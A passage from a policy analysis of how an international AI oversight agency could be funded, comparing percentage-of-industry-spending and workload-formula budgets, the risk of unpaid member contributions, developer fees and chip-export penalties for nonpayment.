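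Members could also leave most of the work to national regulators. Belfield contrasts his proposed agency, which would monitor companies and data centres, with a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify governments, as ICAO does in aviation. ICAO's audits of states cost only about C$11 million a year. An AI body that audited only national regulators could therefore cost less than the review agency, but countries that host developers would have to pay for their own competent inspectors. The international body would also have to detect when a national regulator was protecting its own industry.

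### A percentage or a workload formula

The agency's members could set its budget each year as a fixed percentage of industry spending. On today's figures, that would be 0.10% for the review agency, 0.33% for the inspection agency and 1.2% for the research agency.

The alternative is to count the work and multiply by unit costs. For the inspection agency, in millions of dollars:

Budget = 31 + 2.1 × topics + 3.8 × models + 0.7 × sites + 6.8 × developers + 2 × millions of chips + 30.8 × training runs

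The $31 million covers rules, human baselines and fixed costs. With 20 topics, 15 models, 100 sites, five developers, 13 million chips and five runs, the total is $414 million. Both methods give this budget today, but their results diverge as the industry grows.

| Budget after tenfold growth, in millions | Needed | Fixed percentage | Formula with today's unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review agency | 204 | 1,300 | 130 |
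| Inspection agency | 1,831 | 4,140 | 718 |
| Research agency | 10,064 | 15,070 | 1,811 |

The fixed percentage gives the review agency more than six times what it needs. Legislators would soon notice the surplus and might cut the percentage for every function, including those that have to keep up with the industry. The percentage comes closest to what the research agency needs, because most of that agency's costs rise in proportion to industry spending.

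A fixed percentage can also leave an agency short of money. If a slump halved industry spending, the inspection agency would receive $207 million. It would still have the same data centres and developers to inspect, and only the reruns would become much cheaper, so it would need about $352 million. It would have to lay off inspectors when developers under financial pressure had more reason to cut corners. A cheaper training method could also cause a shortfall. If it let twenty small companies each release one dangerous model, reviewing the models would cost another $76 million, but the companies might add almost nothing to industry spending.

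Contributions also depend on how spending is measured. Anthropic's would be 60% higher if it were based on the third quarter alone instead of the first nine months, partly because of the premium for short-term capacity.

The workload formula adjusts well to a slump or a sudden rise in submissions, but it provides too little money when each item becomes harder to oversee. After tenfold growth, it covers 200 sites but makes no allowance for each being five times as large, and it covers five training runs at the old unit cost. The inspection agency would receive about 40% of what it needed. Members could correct this by revising the unit costs, but they would have to do so often. At the rate Anthropic's compute bill has been growing, spending rises tenfold in about nineteen months, while ICAO's members set its budget for three years at a time.

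Funding by formula can also give an agency too much money. An agency that receives $3.8 million per model has a reason to count every minor update as a new model, while developers that pay fees per model have a reason to undercount. An outside auditor could settle such disputes by comparing the hours reviewers actually spent. Audits are less useful for research into unknown dangers, because nobody can count discoveries in advance.

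The most sensible compromise may be to use a formula for staff and a percentage for compute. The formula's unit costs would be revised every year, and developers would reserve a share of their chips for reruns and experiments.

### When members don't pay

Both rules determine what an agency should receive, but its members may not pay. In May 2026 the EU warned the IAEA's budget committee of an unprecedented rise in unpaid contributions. Members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had charged them for its 2025 regular budget, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, 2026). The IAEA still spent 99.8% of that budget in 2025, so the arrears hadn't yet stopped its work, but the EU feared the agency might run out of cash.

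If the inspection agency's members left 30% of its $414 million budget unpaid, it would have $290 million. If it still fully funded its staff and the chip registry, about $30 million would remain for reruns, enough to check one of the five training runs. A budget that matches the workload exactly has no surplus to cover such a shortfall.

With 30% arrears, a fixed percentage would still raise about $2.9 billion after tenfold growth, well above the $1.8 billion the agency needs. After a slump, the agency would already be short of money, and arrears would reduce what it collected to $145 million, about two fifths of what it needed. A cash reserve of four months' spending, or about $138 million in today's budget, would cover one year of 30% arrears under either rule, but only if members later paid what they owed.

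How members divide the bill also affects the risk. Curl recommends charging countries according to their stake in the work. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges members partly by the size of their merchant fleets. For AI, the obvious measure is each country's share of the chips. A country with three quarters of them would owe about $310 million of the inspection agency's budget and could stop most of the agency's work by not paying. The United States and China would probably owe the most, and neither has signed the Norwegian and Finnish initiative.

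Voluntary donations are even less secure. According to Curl, they make up more than three quarters of the World Health Organization's budget. Some observers believed the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's money. He argues that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if every donor withdrew.

Charging developers directly would reduce the agency's dependence on governments. Curl estimates that audit fees of about $200,000 from each of 45 companies would raise roughly $10 million a year, which would pay for less than a tenth of the review agency. If the five frontier developers instead paid the full cost of reviews, inspection, supervision, the registry and reruns, they would cover $341 million of the inspection agency's $414 million. Each would owe about $68 million a year, or 0.27% of its compute bill. Governments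 would then owe $73 million, and if 30% of that went unpaid, the agency would be short $22 million. But the agency can't tax companies, so the countries that host them would have to pass laws requiring the fees.

An international AI agency could penalize late payment by withholding model evaluations or emergency assistance. It shouldn't withhold inspections, because a government that wanted to hide a training run would then have a reason to stop paying. Existing organizations treat arrears differently. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote over unpaid dues in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union withholds technical help from members in arrears. CERN was more lenient during Greece's debt crisis, temporarily suspending the country's fees instead of expelling it.

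Belfield's proposed chip agreement could provide a stronger penalty for nonpayment. Its members would export advanced chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards, and they could also require those countries to pay their contributions. Companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. But the threat works only against countries that import chips, so those that control the supply could fall behind on their contributions without losing access.
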